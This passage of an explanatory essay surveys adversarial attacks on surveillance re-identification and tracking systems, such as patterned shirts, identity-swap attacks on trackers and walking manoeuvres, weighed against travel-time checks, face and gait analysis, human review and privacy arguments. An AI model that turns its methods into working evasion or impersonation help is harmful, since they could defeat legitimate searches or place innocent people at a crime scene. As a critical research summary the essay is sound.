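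Track also lets an operator search by description, with no query picture for an attacker to alter. A worn pattern could be more useful against this kind of search than against a picture search, where it has to look different to each camera. If the operator searches for a red coat, the pattern only has to make the model misread the coat, and it can do so in the same way on every camera.

Agencies can add videos from YouTube, doorbell cameras and phones to Track. People who upload their own footage can change its pixels beforehand, as digital attacks require. Those who want to hide could simply not upload the video, but others might alter it to make someone in the footage match another person. Video compression would probably remove part of the perturbation, as JPEG compression did in tests on re-ID.

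Avigilon (2026) sells another such product, Appearance Search, which uses deep learning to look for a person in hours of video from several sites. Unlike Track, it also analyses faces.

### A detector and many frames

If the detector misses a person, the re-ID model never receives an image of them. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera whose software drew a box around him and labelled it "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held up a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert and came back when he took the shirt away.

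Hiding from a whole network is much harder, because the network needs only one good crop. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer in 95% of frames, independently in each frame. Over 60 frames, the detector would still produce three crops on average, and the chance of it producing none would be under 5%. Consecutive frames look alike, so misses would tend to cluster and the real chance of producing no crops would be higher, but a walk past several cameras gives the detector many fresh opportunities.

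Repeated sightings also weaken patterns that target re-ID. In the advPattern trial, the model usually missed the wearer, but it matched four of the five wearers at position 13, so it would have matched at least four if they had all walked through the 14 positions. Repeated sightings help an attacker who is impersonating someone, because a single convincing match may be enough to draw attention to the chosen target. At each of four positions, the target ranked first for four of the five wearers.

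Averaging the embeddings of many frames reduces the influence of a single odd frame, but it didn't stop Ding and colleagues' attack on video re-ID, which had full access to the model and added the same pattern to every frame. In *Adversarial Self-Attack Defense and Spatial-Temporal Relation Mining*, a 2023 paper on video re-ID by Li, Xu and colleagues, "self-attack" is a training method that treats ordinary changes in pose, background and camera as perturbations. The method creates no attacked pictures, so the paper isn't further evidence about such attacks.

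### Swapping two people in a tracker

Surveillance software may also use a multi-object tracker, which links the boxes around each person in consecutive frames into a track with an ID number. The tracker predicts where each person will appear next, then assigns the new boxes to existing tracks to minimize the total mismatch. Many trackers also compare re-ID embeddings within one camera's view. If two people swap IDs, the operator sees the wrong person under each number from then on.

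*Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes TraSw, an attack on tracking software carried out when two people overlap in the picture. It alters the video so that each person's embedding resembles the other's track, and also shifts the detected boxes. On the MOT17 dataset, it made the tracker FairMOT lose the targeted person's original track in 91.0% of cases, after altering fewer than five frames on average.

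When TraSw could alter up to 20 frames, it succeeded in 81.2% of cases by attacking only the embeddings. It succeeded in 90.0% by only shifting the boxes, so a more robust re-ID model would not have protected this tracker.

The error can last because FairMOT keeps a running average of each person's appearance:

$$a_t = \alpha\, a_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, f_t$$

Here *a* is the stored appearance, *f* is the embedding from the new frame, and α sets how slowly the average changes. If α is 0.9, four attacked frames make up 34% of the stored appearance. Once the IDs have swapped, the tracker updates each track with genuine pictures of the wrong person, which reinforces the mistake.

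Other trackers store a collection of past embeddings for each person instead of an average. In *BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2024), the attack added misleading embeddings to two people's collections over three frames, while their positions kept the IDs correct. In the next two frames, it made swapping the two IDs look like the better overall assignment. Each collection then contained a genuine embedding of the other person, so the swap continued after the attack stopped.

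BankTweak changed pixel values by at most 4/255 and lowered DeepSORT's IDF1, which measures how well a tracker keeps identities correct, from 79.8 to 58.0. The test clips had 30 frames and the attack ended at frame 19, so the test only shows that the error lasted for the remaining 11 frames, probably less than a second. An identity swap that lasted for minutes would be much more useful to an attacker.

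Both attacks require full knowledge of the models and write access to the video. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, call BankTweak impractical for similar reasons. They attacked newer trackers that pass a learned memory from frame to frame. This memory smooths out a disturbance in a single frame, but once corrupted, it carries the error forward. Their attacks increased identity switches more than tenfold in some tests. They also simulated attacks that disturb the camera with sound or electromagnetic interference, which would not require access to the video files.

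An attacker can also confuse a tracker just by how they walk. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who catches up with another pedestrian and stops abruptly. The tracker predicts that the attacker will keep moving, so the predicted position lands on the other pedestrian, who may then receive the attacker's ID. An attacker who starts in front can wait until the pedestrian passes and then speed up.

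The researchers filmed these manoeuvres from a rooftop. The table shows the percentage of trials in which an ID moved from one person to the other, first with the attack and then when two people crossed paths without one.

| Tracker | Uses re-ID | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 30 / 8 | 32.5 / 6 |
| ByteTrack | No | 40 / 12 | 30 / 8 |
| OC-SORT | No | 27.5 / 6 | 32.5 / 6 |
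| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 45 / 14 | 22.5 / 10 |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 6.5 / 4 | 5 / 2 |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Re-ID helped Deep OC-SORT only when the two people dressed differently, in which case the attack succeeded half as often. StrongSORT resisted every attempt in this setting, but it failed in 84% of simulated attacks in which the attacker followed a computed path and looked identical to the other pedestrian. Wang and colleagues attribute part of StrongSORT's resistance to the way it predicts motion, so re-ID may not be the only reason for it.

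This is the most practical of the tracking attacks because it needs no printed pattern and no access to the model or video, but it works only near another person and within one camera's view. When the two people separate and reach the next camera, a re-ID search with a clean crop of each could still tell them apart.

### Travel times between cameras

A person who leaves one camera's view can't appear ten seconds later on another camera a kilometre away. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial-Temporal Person Re-identification*, used this fact to improve searches. For each pair of cameras, they recorded how long people in the training data took to move between them, then combined these times with visual similarity. This raised rank-1 accuracy from 91.2% to 98.1% on Market-1501 and from 83.8% to 94.4% on DukeMTMC-reID.

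In *Improving Person Re-Identification with Temporal Constraints*, Dietlmeier, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that timestamps also helped in a busy setting. Using images from five cameras at Dublin airport, they reported gains of 37.43% in mAP and 30.22% in rank-1.

These gains are for clean pictures. How much travel times help against an attack depends on how strictly the system applies them. With their published settings, Wang, Lai and colleagues score each gallery picture as

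$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5s}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+2e^{-5t}}$$

where *s* is the visual similarity and *t* is the estimated probability of that travel time for the same person. Take the attack by Bai and colleagues that cut the similarity to the true match to 0.105 and raised the similarity to a stranger to 0.803. Suppose that *t* is 0.1 for the true match and zero for the stranger, who could not have made the journey in time. The true match scores 0.28 and the stranger 0.33, so the attack still succeeds.

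The formula is deliberately lenient because, as Wang, Lai and colleagues point out, a thief may walk faster than other people, and a strict rule might exclude the thief's pictures. But a strict rule would make evasion much harder. If it left only the true match and 20 strangers, the operator could look at all 21 pictures, so it would hardly matter if the attack had ranked the true match last. However, *Learning Instance-level Spatial-Temporal Patterns for Person Re-identification* (2021) argues that simple time limits cannot cope with very large galleries and complex cases.

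A strict rule would force an impersonator to choose someone who could have been in the right place at the right time. It would also make a successful impersonation more convincing, because the time and place would seem to confirm the match.

### Faces, gait and human review

Avigilon advertises that face analysis lets its Appearance Search recognise people after they change clothes, so an attacker in a patterned shirt would also have to cover or disguise their face. But cameras often don't capture a usable face, and re-ID is most useful in those cases. Gait could also help identify someone in a printed shirt or a new coat, though a short or partly blocked view may show too little of how the person walks.

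Track is more vulnerable to changes of clothing because it doesn't use faces. Veritone's Jon Gacek told StateScoop (2024) that Track relies on attributes such as height and distinguishing clothing or marks. CLIP-ReID's results after a change of clothes suggest how much accuracy such a system could lose even without an adversarial pattern, although Track may use other models and more information.

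Gacek calls Track a "culling tool" that speeds up the search for important parts of a video. When it is used that way, a person should review every match before anyone acts on it. Reviewers could easily reject some false matches, such as a man returned in a search for a woman. Review is less useful against evasion, because reviewers can't check pictures the software never shows them. To find those pictures, they would have to look further down the list or watch the original footage.

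Police use of face recognition gives reason to doubt that officers will always review matches carefully. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports a Washington Post finding that many departments forbid arrests based only on a face match, but many make them anyway. A re-ID match is usually weaker evidence than a clear face match because many people own similar clothes. Low-resolution footage also makes it harder for the reviewer to notice a mistake, especially if the attacker impersonates someone of similar build.

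### Attacks as a threat and as protection

Most researchers present these attacks as a danger to public safety. Bai and colleagues warn about commercial surveillance systems, and *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, the Cranfield study supported by Bedfordshire Police, calls the weakness a critical risk. The argument is strongest when a search has a specific, serious purpose. Queen Mary University of London says its re-ID technology helped to solve a $32 million theft in the US and a murder in Australia, and Veritone advertises Track for finding missing people, including trafficking victims. If suspects can evade such searches, the system fails in the cases that best justify having it.

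Impersonation can also harm an innocent person. If a burglar wears a pattern that matches a particular neighbour, the software could add the burglar's pictures to the neighbour's timeline and place the neighbour at the scene. The neighbour would then need independent evidence of being elsewhere, and might not know that software had produced the match. According to Fortune, most police departments don't have to report when they use face recognition, and few keep records of it. If they treat re-ID the same way, a defence lawyer would have trouble finding out that there was a match to challenge.

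Others see evasion as protection against surveillance that people haven't agreed to and can't easily avoid. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) says that at least a dozen US states limit the use of face recognition. Track may fall outside such laws because clothing isn't biometric data. Yet Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told MIT Technology Review that following someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack every day is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". His colleague Jay Stanley called Track "a potentially authoritarian technology" and worried about its use by federal agencies that were monitoring immigrants and had detained activists. Weckert designed his shirt after Berlin police installed cameras with object recognition outside a popular subway station. A way to avoid automated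 tracking in such places could protect protesters' freedom of assembly when the law does not.

The privacy argument supports evasion but not impersonation, which protects one person by exposing another. Even evasion can affect strangers, because someone always comes first in a ranked list. An operator would probably dismiss most of these people at a glance, but could suspect someone who looked similar. A shirt that hides its wearer from the detector avoids this problem.
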